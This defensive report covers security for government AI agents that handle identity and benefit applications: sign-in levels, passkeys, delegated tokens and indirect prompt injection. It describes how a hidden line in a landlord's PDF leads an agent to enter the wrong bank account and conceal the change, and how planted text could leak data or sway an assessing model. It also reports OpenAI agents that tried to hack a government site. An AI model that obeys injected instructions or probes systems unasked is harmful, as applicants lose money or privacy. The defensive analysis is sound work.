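# Security controls for government AI assistants that handle identity and applications

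## What government AI assistants do and how an application can be attacked

A government AI assistant is a public service that uses a language model to answer questions and may also act for a member of the public. The simplest assistants only answer questions. For example, someone who asks whether the state can help with the rent gets a paragraph and a link. Others now fetch official certificates, fill in forms and prepare applications. An assistant that acts in this way is an agent. Agents pose a greater security risk because a wrong action may send money or disclose a record before anyone notices, whereas a person can check a wrong answer before relying on it.

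Suppose Ana applies for housing benefit. She uploads her tenancy agreement, which shows rent of 900 a month, and asks for payment into her account ending 4821. An attacker wants the money to go to an account ending 7730. The attacker could redirect the payment at several points between Ana's first message and the first payment, and at other points someone could steal her data.

### How a language model becomes an agent

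A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file, look up a benefit record or send a form. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software that can do those things, so that the model's output determines which of them the software does.

The software gives the model a list of tools. Each tool is a named operation with blanks to fill, such as "read this document" or "enter this value in this field". The model produces either a reply to the user or a request for a tool, with the blanks filled in. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text the model has already received, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final reply or the software stops the loop.

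The model reaches the benefit system only through the surrounding software, so a developer can make that software refuse a request no matter what text led the model to produce it. The operator's instructions, Ana's messages and the contents of her documents all reach the model as text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which of them has authority.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), by cyber security agencies from five countries, describes much the same arrangement. Its diagram of an agent contains a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The paper also lists the privileges an agent needs, meaning its permissions to use tools and systems, and notes that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task. According to the paper, an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot because it pursues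 underspecified objectives and makes long-term plans without continuous human intervention. Ana's request, "Help me with my rent", is an underspecified objective because she has not named a form or the order in which to complete it.

A government agent needs three more parts around this core. An identity service establishes who the applicant is. A back-end system, which usually belongs to the department that runs the benefit, stores applications and supports the decision on each claim. Logs record what happened, so staff can repair faults and investigate complaints.

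### The path of one application

In a service that lets an agent prepare the whole form, Ana's application would travel roughly like this:

1. Ana opens the official portal, the genuine government website or app for applications, and signs in. The identity service checks her evidence and passes a confirmed identity to the portal.
2. The agent receives an access token, a short-lived digital pass that lets software use a service within stated limits.
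3. Ana writes that she needs help with her rent. The software sends her message to the model together with the operator's instructions, and the model requests the tool that opens the housing benefit form.
4. Ana uploads the tenancy agreement. A tool extracts its text, and the model requests that the software enter 900 in the rent field.
5. Ana gives her bank details, and the account ending 4821 goes into the payment field in the same way.
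6. The portal shows Ana the completed form. She proves her identity again and approves it.
7. The back-end system stores the application, and officials or fixed rules decide the claim. If it succeeds, the payments go to whatever account the stored form names.

Each of these steps can leave a log entry, and some leave several, because the portal, the model supplier and the benefit department may each keep their own logs. The parts of the system also tend to have different owners. Mary Bati is chief information officer of the National Design Studio, the White House unit behind the American assistant America.gov. She said that her team does not own the functions that people will reach through the assistant. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) reported that she sees the chatbot as a "doorway" to the passport back end, which the State Department hosts. A weakness in the assistant can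 therefore cause a loss in a department that did not build it.

### What the deployed assistants do

America.gov opened on 29 September 2026 as an information service. FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026) reports that the site draws on roughly 29,000 government websites and that Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, said it runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Users need no account. They can speak their questions in English, Spanish or French, and can upload a PDF from an agency and ask what it means. The tool can guide a person through an application but cannot file it, according to Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026).

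That limit is temporary, because forms, applications and renewals are due on the site in 2027. Gebbia gave the example of a person who changes their name after marriage and submits the documents without leaving the platform. *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reported that the president also signed an executive order at the launch that requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. The order also makes Login.gov, the federal sign-in service, the way to sign in.

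Passports come first, but the announced dates differ. At the launch, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised online applications for first passports "starting next year", according to IANS's *First US passport to go fully online* (2026). By early November, FedScoop reported, Bati was saying that the service would start in December 2026 and reach most of the population before 2028. Anguiano Monárrez (2026), in *Estados Unidos renovará el diseño de su pasaporte*, also gave December, citing the State Department's ShareAmerica site. But Sanchez (2026), in *New Online Passport Application Process for Newly Naturalized Cubans Starts Monday*, cited a Federal Register notice for a pilot running from Monday 16 November to 20 November 2027. Dille (2026), in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*, also described a pilot, accessed through America.gov. A small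 pilot in November and a wider opening in December would fit most of these statements. These are all statements about future plans, so they don't show that anyone has applied yet.

The pilot's opening phase, as Sanchez describes it, covers only two groups of adults living in the United States: people who apply for a first passport with a certificate of naturalisation, and people who once held a passport but cannot use the renewal form. Applicants answer eligibility questions on America.gov, prove their identity through Login.gov, and then return to check their details and upload a photograph. Last, they record a video of themselves swearing that the information is true, and a State Department official reviews the recording with the rest of the file. The assistant leads people to the service, but little in that sequence requires a language model to choose an action. The steps could run as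 an ordinary web form with a human decision at the end.

Ukraine let its assistant complete a service earlier. Diia.AI, on the government's Diia portal, entered open testing in September 2025, issuing income certificates to users who requested them in the chat. It later added residency certificates and links for paying fines. A certificate repeats information the state already holds about the person requesting it, so a mistake would most likely disclose something private rather than redirect a payment. For fines, the assistant provides a link and the user makes the payment.

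South Korea has put its AI National Secretary inside two services that people already use, the search platform Naver and the messaging app KakaoTalk. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety agreed the project with the two companies in October 2025, and the assistant's first tasks are official certificates and bookings of public facilities. Using existing services is convenient, but it places a private platform between the citizen and the government's back end, and the accounts on that platform also need protection.

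The United Kingdom has moved more slowly towards assistants that take actions for users. Since 2023, the Government Digital Service has tested GOV.UK Chat with limited groups of users. The chatbot answers questions using the guidance published on GOV.UK. In January 2026, the government chose the AI company Anthropic to help build a pilot agent for GOV.UK, starting with support for people looking for work.

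### Four ways Ana's application can go wrong

Housing benefit is a harder case than a certificate, because the application itself names the account that will receive the money every month.

An attacker who has Ana's password can sign in to the official portal, ask the agent for housing benefit in her name and give the account ending 7730. The agent, the form and the back end all work as designed, but for the wrong person. Multi-factor authentication protects the sign-in by requiring at least two different kinds of evidence, such as a device and a PIN. It helps less if the attacker picks up Ana's phone after she has signed in. For that case the service needs reauthentication, a new proof of identity during an open session, and in particular step-up authentication, which is required when the next action is riskier than the earlier ones.

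A document can change what the agent does even when Ana herself is at the keyboard. Her tenancy agreement came from a landlord or letting agency, who may have taken it from an online template, and she may never have read the last pages. Suppose one of those pages contains a line of white text on a white background, instructing any AI system that reads it to enter the account ending 7730. Ana cannot see the line, but the tool that extracts the text passes it to the model with everything else. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The first safeguards are training the model to disregard such text and filtering documents for it. Because some attacks will get through, a developer can also limit what the agent may do once it has read untrusted content, meaning material whose author the operator does not control. Transaction binding cryptographically ties Ana's approval to the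 exact content she approved, including the account number.

Ana may also never reach the real service. She searches for help with her rent and opens a fraudulent government site with the right crest and a chatbot. She uploads the agreement and types in her bank details. Improving the genuine agent would not have helped her, because she never used it. Sanchez reports that the State Department tells passport applicants that nobody else can sign or submit an application for them, and warns that websites offering to do so may be fraudulent and expose addresses and Social Security numbers. One safeguard is a passkey, a cryptographic sign-in key that works only for the web domain where its owner registered it. Other safeguards recognise and block the site before Ana types anything. A false portal can also lead to impersonation, since whoever collects her password there can try it on the official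 portal.

The last failure, exposure of Ana's personal data, can happen even when her application succeeds and the money reaches the right account. The logs may hold her address, rent, bank details and the full text of her agreement. A member of staff who knows her might read them, or an intruder might use a stolen staff account to copy all the logs. Masking replaces personal data with blanks or labels before a system stores or shows it. Role-based access control uses job roles to decide who can read the rest, and a tamper-evident log records who read it and makes later changes or deletions to that record detectable.

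This last problem is much easier for a service that only answers questions, such as America.gov. According to its privacy notice, the AI providers do not retain prompts or responses, and the site may keep a response for up to two hours under a hash of the prompt (a fixed-length code computed from it) instead of the prompt itself. The White House did not immediately answer FedScoop's request for more detail on how the platform protects privacy. Even if America.gov fully keeps this promise, a benefits agency could not adopt it for applications, because the agency has to be able to show, perhaps years later, what Ana submitted and which account she approved.

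### Whether agents should handle such applications at all

The Canadian centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI* with the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The paper's central recommendation is that organisations use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never grant it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also asks organisations to consider whether they could do the job at lower risk without an agent, including by removing a low-value process altogether.

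Ana's application fails both parts of that test. It contains her address and details of her finances, and an error could leave her without rent money. Taken literally, the recommendation would rule out using agents for housing benefit and for much of what governments have announced. An income certificate may be low-risk, because issuing one changes nobody's entitlement, but income is sensitive information.

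The governments' case starts from the problems with the present arrangements. Vought (2026), in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, argued that poor digital services make people lose time "or even access to critical services". Rubio described the search for a first passport as a "maze", and promised an end to printed forms, appointments and the "middleman" whom people pay for help. There is also a security argument. Vought noted that bad websites push people towards telephone, in-person and paper channels that are often less secure. People who cannot follow the official process are also likely to use the sites that the State Department warns about. Keeping agents out does not make Ana's application safe, since she may hand the same documents to a stranger who offers to fill in the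 form.

That argument has merit, but it supports a simpler service more directly than it supports an agent. A single sign-in and a well-made form would remove much of the complexity, which is close to what Sanchez describes for the passport pilot. The case for an agent is strongest when the task itself is difficult, such as working out which benefit applies, finding the relevant clause in a long agreement, or explaining a question to someone who reads the language poorly.

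Governments have partly followed the agencies' advice by releasing these services in stages. America.gov answered questions before it handled any application, and its first application service excludes minors and anyone who must submit affidavits or court orders. Diia.AI began with a single certificate. Releasing services in this order keeps early mistakes small and gives officials time to find faults, and it follows the spirit of the advice as long as the early tasks stay modest. It doesn't settle how to protect later, riskier tasks, where the safeguards around the agent must provide the protection that the choice of task provided before. A pilot without incidents doesn't prove much about those safeguards, because an attacker gains little from a service that issues certificates to their rightful owners and much more from one that decides where rent money is sent.

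## How an applicant signs in and gives the agent limited authority

Before the agent can open a form in Ana's name, the official portal must verify that the person at the keyboard is Ana, which takes two checks. Identity proofing establishes who she is, usually once, when a sign-in service compares her documents with official records. Authentication establishes at every sign-in that the same person has come back. An attacker can exploit weak proofing to open an account as Ana and sign in to it easily for years, or exploit weak authentication to take over her account after she has proved her identity.

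The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grades the two checks on separate scales in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025). A third scale covers federation, in which a sign-in service such as Login.gov confirms Ana's identity to another agency's portal. An agency chooses a level on each scale based on the harm a mistake would cause.

| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
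|---|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing (IAL) | Basic details match credible records, with some link to the applicant | More evidence and stricter checks that it is genuine and hers | Trained staff deal with the applicant on site and collect a biometric, such as a fingerprint |
| Authentication (AAL) | One factor is enough | Two different factors, with a phishing-resistant option | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant key that nobody can copy off its device |
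| Federation (FAL) | The sign-in service sends a signed statement of identity | Adds protection against an attacker who inserts a stolen statement | The user also proves to the portal directly that she holds a key or device |

A sign-in method is phishing-resistant if a false site that captures its output cannot use it to sign in elsewhere.

IAL1, the lowest level of identity proofing, changed meaning in this edition. Under NIST's 2017 rules, a service at IAL1 collected no evidence of identity, but the level now requires a modest check. *Identity Verification* (Cruz Cain, 2026), testimony to Congress by a director of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, still used the old meaning a year after the new edition came out. A contract that asks for "IAL1" therefore has to name the edition.

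Housing benefit would probably need level 2 for both proofing and authentication, since a false applicant could collect money every month. In Login.gov's online proofing, as Cruz Cain describes it, the user uploads both sides of a state identity card. The data broker LexisNexis looks for signs of tampering and checks that the details belong to one person. A separate service checks the licence data, and LexisNexis then confirms that the phone number belongs to the user. People who cannot upload a card, or prefer not to, can finish at a post office.

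In May 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, stated in a contract document that fraudulent accounts had passed its level 2 checks, and its anti-fraud team expected the attempts to become far more sophisticated. Cruz Cain also recalled that the Social Security Administration has reported criminals using beneficiaries' personal information to redirect their benefit payments, a fraud very close to the one that threatens Ana.

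### Passwords, codes, prompts and passkeys

The safety of Ana's account depends largely on how she signs in. The common methods differ most when she is on a relay site, a fake sign-in page that passes whatever she enters to the real one.

| Method | What Ana does | What a relay site gains |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Types a secret she remembers | The password, which works until she changes it |
| Text-message code | Types a code sent to her phone | The code, which works once within a few minutes |
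| App prompt | Taps "approve" on her phone | Her approval of a sign-in that the attacker started |
| Passkey | Unlocks her device with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN | Nothing that works on the official site |

Suppose an attacker's relay site copies the official sign-in page at an address one letter away from the real one. When Ana, an applicant, types her password there, the relay's software enters it on the official site a second later. The official site texts a six-digit code to her phone. She types the code into the relay's page, and the software passes it on before it expires. The password and code are both correct, and nothing in the code shows which page Ana typed it on, so the official site opens a session in the attacker's browser.

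App prompts fail in much the same way, because Ana expects a prompt at that moment and approves it. Some apps make her enter a number from the sign-in page. This stops an attacker who sends prompts at random until she gives in, but a relay can copy the number onto its own page. An attacker can also receive codes sent by text message without any false site, by persuading the phone company to move Ana's number to another SIM card.

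### A passkey sign-in, step by step

When Ana registers a passkey, her device creates two mathematically linked keys. The sign-in service stores the public key. The private key stays on her device, or in an encrypted store that copies it between her devices, and it is tied to the service's domain. Later sign-ins go like this:

1. The service sends Ana's browser a challenge, a long random number that it will accept only once.
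2. The browser works out which domain it is connected to and looks for a passkey registered there.
3. The device asks Ana to unlock it. Her fingerprint, face or PIN never leaves the device.
4. The device uses the private key to sign a set of data that includes the challenge, the address of the page and a hash of the domain.
5. The browser sends the signature and the signed data to the service.
6. The service checks the signature with Ana's public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent and that the address is its own.

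In the web standard behind passkeys, Web Authentication, the device computes

signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C))

where A is the device's record, with the hash of the domain and a flag showing that Ana unlocked it. C is the browser's record of the challenge and the page address, SHA-256 is a hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. The sign-in counts as multi-factor authentication because an attacker would need the device and a way to unlock it.

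A relay sitting between Ana and the official service can fetch a fresh challenge and pass it to her browser. But the page she is on belongs to the relay's domain, where she has no passkey, and browsers won't let a page request a passkey that belongs to an unrelated domain. If the relay gets her to create a new passkey, the official service has no matching public key, and the signed data contain the wrong address. Replaying an old response fails because its challenge has already been used. Ana doesn't have to notice the misspelt address, because the browser checks the domain for her.

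Fallback methods can undo much of this protection. The relay can show Ana a message saying that passkeys are unavailable and ask for a text code instead. If her account still accepts codes, the attack works as before. NIST requires services at AAL2 to offer a phishing-resistant method, and its detailed rules say they should encourage people to use it. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* make phishing resistance compulsory only at AAL3. Login.gov lets users choose text messages, according to Cruz Cain, so Ana could meet the AAL2 standard and still lose her account to a relay. An agency that wants the full benefit of passkeys has to stop accepting codes from people who have a passkey. It then needs a carefully designed recovery process for anyone who loses a phone, because an attacker will try that next.

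A passkey also does not stop malicious software from stealing the session from Ana's computer after a genuine sign-in, or protect her from a fake site set up only to collect her bank details.

### One account for federal services

In the United States, a large share of these sign-ins will go through Login.gov. Executive Order 14432, which President Trump signed at the launch of America.gov, makes Login.gov the site's authentication service. *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, reports that the order covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. The order builds on Vought's August memorandum, which gives agencies two years to offer Login.gov on public websites where individuals sign in on their own behalf, and one year for the most heavily used services. Sign-in is part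 of America.gov's second phase. FedScoop reports that in this phase people will go to America.gov, sign in with Login.gov and then see the services open to them.

Bureaucracy Times objected that this concentrates risk. The order includes a promise not to create a central federal system of records about Americans. Agencies could honour that by keeping their own records, but a single credential would still open all of them, and the order does not specify what logs its use would create. Before the order, Nevins (2025) made a broader case in a law review article, *Login.gov and the Uncertain Early Life of America's National Digital ID*. By May 2024 people had created more than 100 million Login.gov accounts for over 480 government websites and services, and Nevins argued that the danger of a catastrophic breach grows with that number. She also expected law enforcement to seek whatever data the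 service keeps. A person whom Login.gov wrongly rejects may also lose access to many services at once.

The government replies that separate accounts have their own weaknesses. Vought argued that agencies now verify the same people repeatedly, at considerable cost, and that a shared service can improve security everywhere at once. GSA's *Login.gov Strengthens Service for the Public and Agency Partners* (2026) adds that privacy protections are built into the service and that its fraud team shares what it learns with other agencies. Separate accounts are also less independent than they look because many people reuse passwords across them. Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026) reports that agencies may keep commercial services such as ID.me and CLEAR alongside Login.gov where it cannot meet a need or where many people already rely on the alternative.

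A shared sign-in page run by one team that gets passkeys right is probably safer than dozens of agencies each running their own password system. But Login.gov's record is a reason for some caution. Nextgov reports that in March 2023 GSA's inspector general found that officials had misled agencies by claiming the service met level 2 for identity proofing when it did not. Remote proofing at that level reached all users only in March 2025.

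The reply is weaker on the damage an attacker can do after getting in, which depends on how much each agency lets a signed-in person do without further checks. Vought's memorandum allows agencies to add their own fraud controls and asks GSA to explore stronger identity verification for riskier transactions. An agency that treats a Login.gov session as permission for every action is fully exposed to the risk of relying on a single login.

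### From Ana's session to the agent's token

After Ana signs in, Login.gov sends the portal a signed statement of her identity. The portal opens a session and stores a long random value, called a session cookie, in her browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every request, so Ana doesn't have to sign in again for each page. Anyone who copies the cookie can use her session until it ends, so sessions need a time limit. At AAL2, NIST recommends ending a session after 24 hours overall or one hour without activity.

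The quickest way to connect the agent would be to give it Ana's cookie or password. It would then have every power that Ana has, and the records would show her as the author of whatever it did. Delegation avoids this by giving the agent a credential of its own. The usual method is OAuth, a family of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical rules. Most people have met it as a screen asking whether an app may see their calendar. For Ana it would work as follows:

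1. The agent's software sends her browser to the authorisation server, the part of the identity system that issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Ana signs in there and sees the agent's name and the permissions in plain words. She agrees.
3. The server sends a one-time code back through her browser.
4. The agent's software proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
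5. The software attaches the token to each request it makes to the housing benefit system, which checks the token before it acts.

Ana's password and passkey never reach the agent. The model doesn't need access to the token either. Ordinary software can hold the token and attach it to requests, so that no instruction in a document can make the model print it.

The agent may also need to reach a system in another department. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin, Campbell and colleagues (2020) describe how software can exchange one token for another that suits a particular system. The agent's software presents a token for Ana and a token for the agent, and the authorisation server returns a new one. In what the standard calls impersonation, the new token identifies only Ana. In delegation, it identifies Ana as the subject and the agent as the actor. A benefits agency needs delegation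 because an official investigating a disputed payment months later must be able to tell whether Ana or the agent entered the account number.

The token for Ana's claim might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | identity.example | The server that issued the token |
| sub | user-58213 | Ana, under a code used for this service |
| act | housing-assistant | The agent acting for her |
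| aud | housing-benefit-system | The only system that should accept the token |
| scope | claim:draft | The permitted action |
| iat, exp | 10:00, 10:15 | When the token starts and stops working |
| jti | 9f27c1 | A serial number for the logs |
| cnf | fingerprint of a key | The key that the agent's software must hold |

The server signs the fields, so changing any of them invalidates the token. Permission to submit a claim would appear as "claim:submit", and permission to change the account where the department sends money as "payment:change". This token has neither, so the benefit system refuses both actions, regardless of what text led the model to request them. The token expires at 10:15, and the system then refuses every request until the software obtains a new one. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but an applicant who reads slowly will need several renewals.

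All this works only if the benefit system enforces the fields. Some older systems save and submit a form in one operation, so they can't limit an agent to drafting until someone separates saving from submitting.

Even a well-enforced token controls only which actions the agent may take, not whether it enters the right values. Drafting a claim includes filling in its payment field, so white text in the tenancy agreement could lead the agent to enter the account ending 7730 without exceeding its permissions. Drafting a claim doesn't trigger a payment, so the change can still be caught, either through rules that cut the agent's permissions after it reads untrusted content or through step-up authentication and a careful check of the form before submission.

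### Stolen tokens and confused deputies

Anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it from any computer until it expires, and tokens leak through badly configured logs and error reports. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (Fett, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes how to tie a token to a key. The agent's software creates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's "cnf" field. With every request, the software sends a signed proof that contains the web address, the type of request, the time and a hash of the token. The benefit system checks the proof against the fingerprint, so a thief who has the token but not the private key cannot use it. Another OAuth standard ties the token to the certificate that the software uses for its encrypted connection. If the software keeps the private key in a secure chip, the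 token is in effect bound to that machine.

Binding doesn't help when the agent itself makes the harmful request, because its own software then adds a valid proof. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the underlying problem. A company let its compiler, a program that translates code, write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills. The user didn't need to break in, because the compiler held authority from both the company and the user and had no way to distinguish which authority a given action relied on.

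A government agent can fail in this way if its developers give it one powerful account that can open every housing claim. Ana's neighbour signs in as himself and asks the agent for the claim at Ana's address. The back end confirms that the agent may read all claims and returns hers. Instructing the model to refuse such requests is weak protection because the neighbour can keep rephrasing. With a delegated token, the agent has no authority of its own. The back end compares the owner of the claim with the person in the "sub" field, finds the neighbour's code there, and refuses the request.

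That comparison cannot catch a landlord's document that turns Ana's own permissions against her, because the "sub" field is then correct throughout.

Sub-agents lengthen the chain of delegation. If the housing assistant passes the tenancy agreement to a document-reading agent, Jones and colleagues' standard allows the token to list both agents, one nested inside the other. The receiving system may consider only the subject and the current actor when it decides whether to grant access. Earlier actors are listed for information, which helps an investigator but does not restrict what any agent can do. The authorisation server therefore has to narrow the permissions at each exchange, so that the document reader can read only the one file it needs.

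### Agents that applicants bring themselves

So far this section has described an agent run by the government, which can register its software, choose its permissions and inspect its logs. Ana may prefer a commercial assistant that she already uses for email and shopping. If that assistant operates her browser, it uses the portal through her signed-in session. The portal receives her session cookie but no token identifying the agent, so the assistant can do whatever Ana can do until the next identity check. If she has given the assistant her password, it can also sign in again later without her.

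A government could treat commercial agents the way banks in some countries treat budgeting apps. The companies that make the agents would register, accept security conditions and obtain delegated tokens like the one above. Ana could choose her assistant, and the portal could still withhold permission to submit. But someone would have to run and police the registration scheme, and Ana's conversation, including her documents, would stay on a company's servers under that company's rules.

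Current policy hardly addresses software agents that act for applicants. NIST's guidelines define a person as a natural person, and they do not explicitly cover software that uses a system's programming interface on someone's behalf. Vought's memorandum excludes websites that only representatives use, and on shared sites it lets agencies decide whether representatives may sign in with Login.gov. An agency that does no more than follow both documents will have a strong sign-in for Ana but no rule for her assistant.

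Standards bodies have begun to address this gap. The OpenID Foundation (2025), the non-profit behind a widely used sign-in standard, concluded in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that existing tools such as OAuth work reasonably well for an agent within one organisation, but less well when agents cross between organisations, run for long periods without the user or hand tasks to other agents. It urged developers to use explicit delegation instead of letting agents impersonate users. A 2025 proposal to the IETF by Senarath and Dissanayaka would add the agent's identity to the OAuth consent step, so that Ana approves a particular agent and the token records both of them. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no force as a standard. In February 2026 the US standards institute's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on how organisations could use existing standards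 to identify agents, authorise them and record their actions. Most of this work adapts OAuth, so a government that builds on delegated tokens now is unlikely to have to start again.

Portals also have to distinguish agents from other automated traffic, including search engines, price scrapers and attackers who test stolen passwords. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). The usual clues are unreliable because any program can label itself as a well-known browser or assistant, and network addresses change hands. Puzzles that test whether visitors are human would shut out the agents that Ana has good reason to use.

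An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth has been developing a firmer test since 2025. The company behind an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs its web requests with the matching private key. The portal fetches the public key and checks the signature, which covers the portal's domain and a short period of validity, so nobody can reuse it on another site or much later. The signature shows which company's software sent the request, but the portal also needs Ana's delegated token to establish that the agent is acting for her. The portal can send a request with both to the drafting service. A request with only a signature might come from a search engine, and the portal can serve it public pages. The portal should strictly limit automated requests that have neither.

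This sorting does not catch an agent working inside Ana's browser, because its requests carry her cookie and look like hers. Portals can watch for signs such as inhumanly fast typing, but an agent can imitate a person by slowing down, and some people who use assistive software can be mistaken for agents. Giving commercial agents an official way to get a token gives honest developers a reason to identify themselves. Because others may not, the portal has to assume that software may be acting in any signed-in session, and require Ana to complete a check herself before an application is submitted or a payment account is changed.

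## How a document can give an agent malicious instructions

A delegated token can stop the agent from submitting Ana's claim, but indirect prompt injection can still change what the agent writes in the claim. The injection is indirect because the malicious instruction arrives in a document, whereas in direct injection the user types it into the chat.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

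Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The operator's instructions, Ana's message and the text of her agreement all go into one row of tokens. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the row and repeats. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to this shared row. Ordinary programs have separate inputs for different kinds of material, while an agent keeps everything in a single "context memory".

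Developers can add markers that show where the document begins and ends, and train the model to give less weight to instructions between them. But the model processes these markers as tokens, in the same calculation as the rest of its input. They make the model less likely to follow instructions in the landlord's text, but it may still do so, for example if a paragraph resembles a notice from the benefits agency.

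The model can't ignore every instruction in a document either. If Ana uploads a letter in which the housing office tells her to enter her rent as a monthly figure, the agent should enter it that way. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, because what the agent reads has to determine what it does. They found that existing tests mostly leave these tasks out, which makes defences that keep documents from influencing the agent look more effective than they are.

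### The comparison with SQL injection

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. In both attacks, someone supplies data and the system treats it as an instruction. For example, a housing office's website might look up claims by surname, using carelessly written code that pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor could then type a surname, a quotation mark to end it, and a new command, which the database would run.

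Developers can completely prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. Their software sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database determines what the command will do before it processes the slot's contents, so it treats anything the visitor types as a surname.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have such a fix. He argued that a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token, so developers have no boundary to enforce. He described the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a version of the confused deputy that nobody can fully repair. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after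 many websites had come to depend on databases without dealing with the risk, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults.

David C's argument is more convincing about how hard prompt injection is to fix than about how much damage it can do. SQL injection can expose a whole database, while prompt injection gives the attacker at most the use of the agent's tools, and Ana's agent can only draft one claim. His argument also concerns current models, and a future design might keep a protected record of where each token came from. For now, training can offer only a low failure rate, which is much weaker protection than a parameterised query because an attacker can search for an input that causes a failure. He concluded that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

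### From the landlord's file to the payment field

Ana's landlord sends her the agreement as a PDF, with a paragraph in white text below the signatures on the last page. The paragraph names the account ending 7730 and instructs any AI system handling the file not to mention the change. Ana sees only empty space there and uploads the file.

The extraction tool copies the text without its colour, so the paragraph looks to the model like the rest of the contract. Ana then gives her own bank details, so the model's input contains two account numbers. The model should request the tool that enters her account, ending 4821, but if the attack succeeds, it makes the same request with the other account number. The benefit system accepts the request because entering an account number is part of drafting a claim. The agent then tells Ana that the form is ready to check, without warning her that it contains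 the wrong account number.

The landlord might want her data instead. In his paragraph, he could ask the agent to open a web address with her details written into it, and the server at that address would record them. This requires a tool that can reach outside addresses. An agent that can only read uploaded files and fill in the form cannot send her details out this way, but it might still copy private details into a field that the landlord will see, for instance if the office writes to landlords to confirm the rent.

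White text is only one hiding place.

| Place | What Ana sees | How the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Page text in white or tiny letters, or behind a picture | A normal page | Extraction ignores colour, size and layers |
| Ordinary small print | A clause she probably skips | The tool extracts it with the rest |
| An image, such as a scan or letterhead | Faint marks, or nothing odd | Text recognition, or a model that accepts images |
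| Metadata, such as the file name, title, comments or image descriptions | Nothing, unless she inspects the file | Software passes it on with the document |
| A linked page | A link to the "full terms" | The agent opens the link |

The linked page has an extra danger, because its owner can change it after Ana or the agency has checked it.

Injected instructions on the web are also usually hidden. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 injections collected from web pages and server responses, about 87% of which were invisible to a person viewing the page. Many were in technical parts of the page that browsers never display. In the displayed part, the most common way to hide them was to make the text nearly the same colour as the background.

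Their experiments suggest that extracting plain text, as Ana's service does, makes the problem worse. They took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model the page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received a snapshot that preserved the page's structure. The researchers attribute the difference to plain text removing the clues that a passage was hidden.

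### Documents that target the agency's own AI

An agency that uses a model to assess claims can also be the victim, because an applicant can hide instructions in the documents he submits. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in his CV for the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. A dishonest applicant for housing benefit could similarly hide an instruction in a payslip for the assessing model to treat his income as verified.

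Researchers have studied malicious instructions in documents mainly with AI systems that review papers or grade work. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues catalogued, six described attacks meant to change a score given by an AI reviewer or evaluator. Outside the laboratory, Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections written to promote job candidates and 502 written to get positive reviews.

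The safeguards around Ana's session do little here because the applicant is the attacker, so he signs in as himself and checks the form willingly. Taking tools away from the assessing model doesn't help much either, since he wants to corrupt its output. The agency can limit the harm by having the model only extract figures, such as the rent of 900, and leaving the decision to an official or fixed rules. Even then, someone has to compare the figures with the visible document.

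An agency that finds hidden text should be slow to accuse the applicant. Ana's landlord could have planted it without her knowledge. Scanned PDFs also often contain an invisible layer of recognised text that makes them searchable, and most of those files are harmless. The content of the hidden text and its likely beneficiary are better evidence than its presence.

### How common injections are

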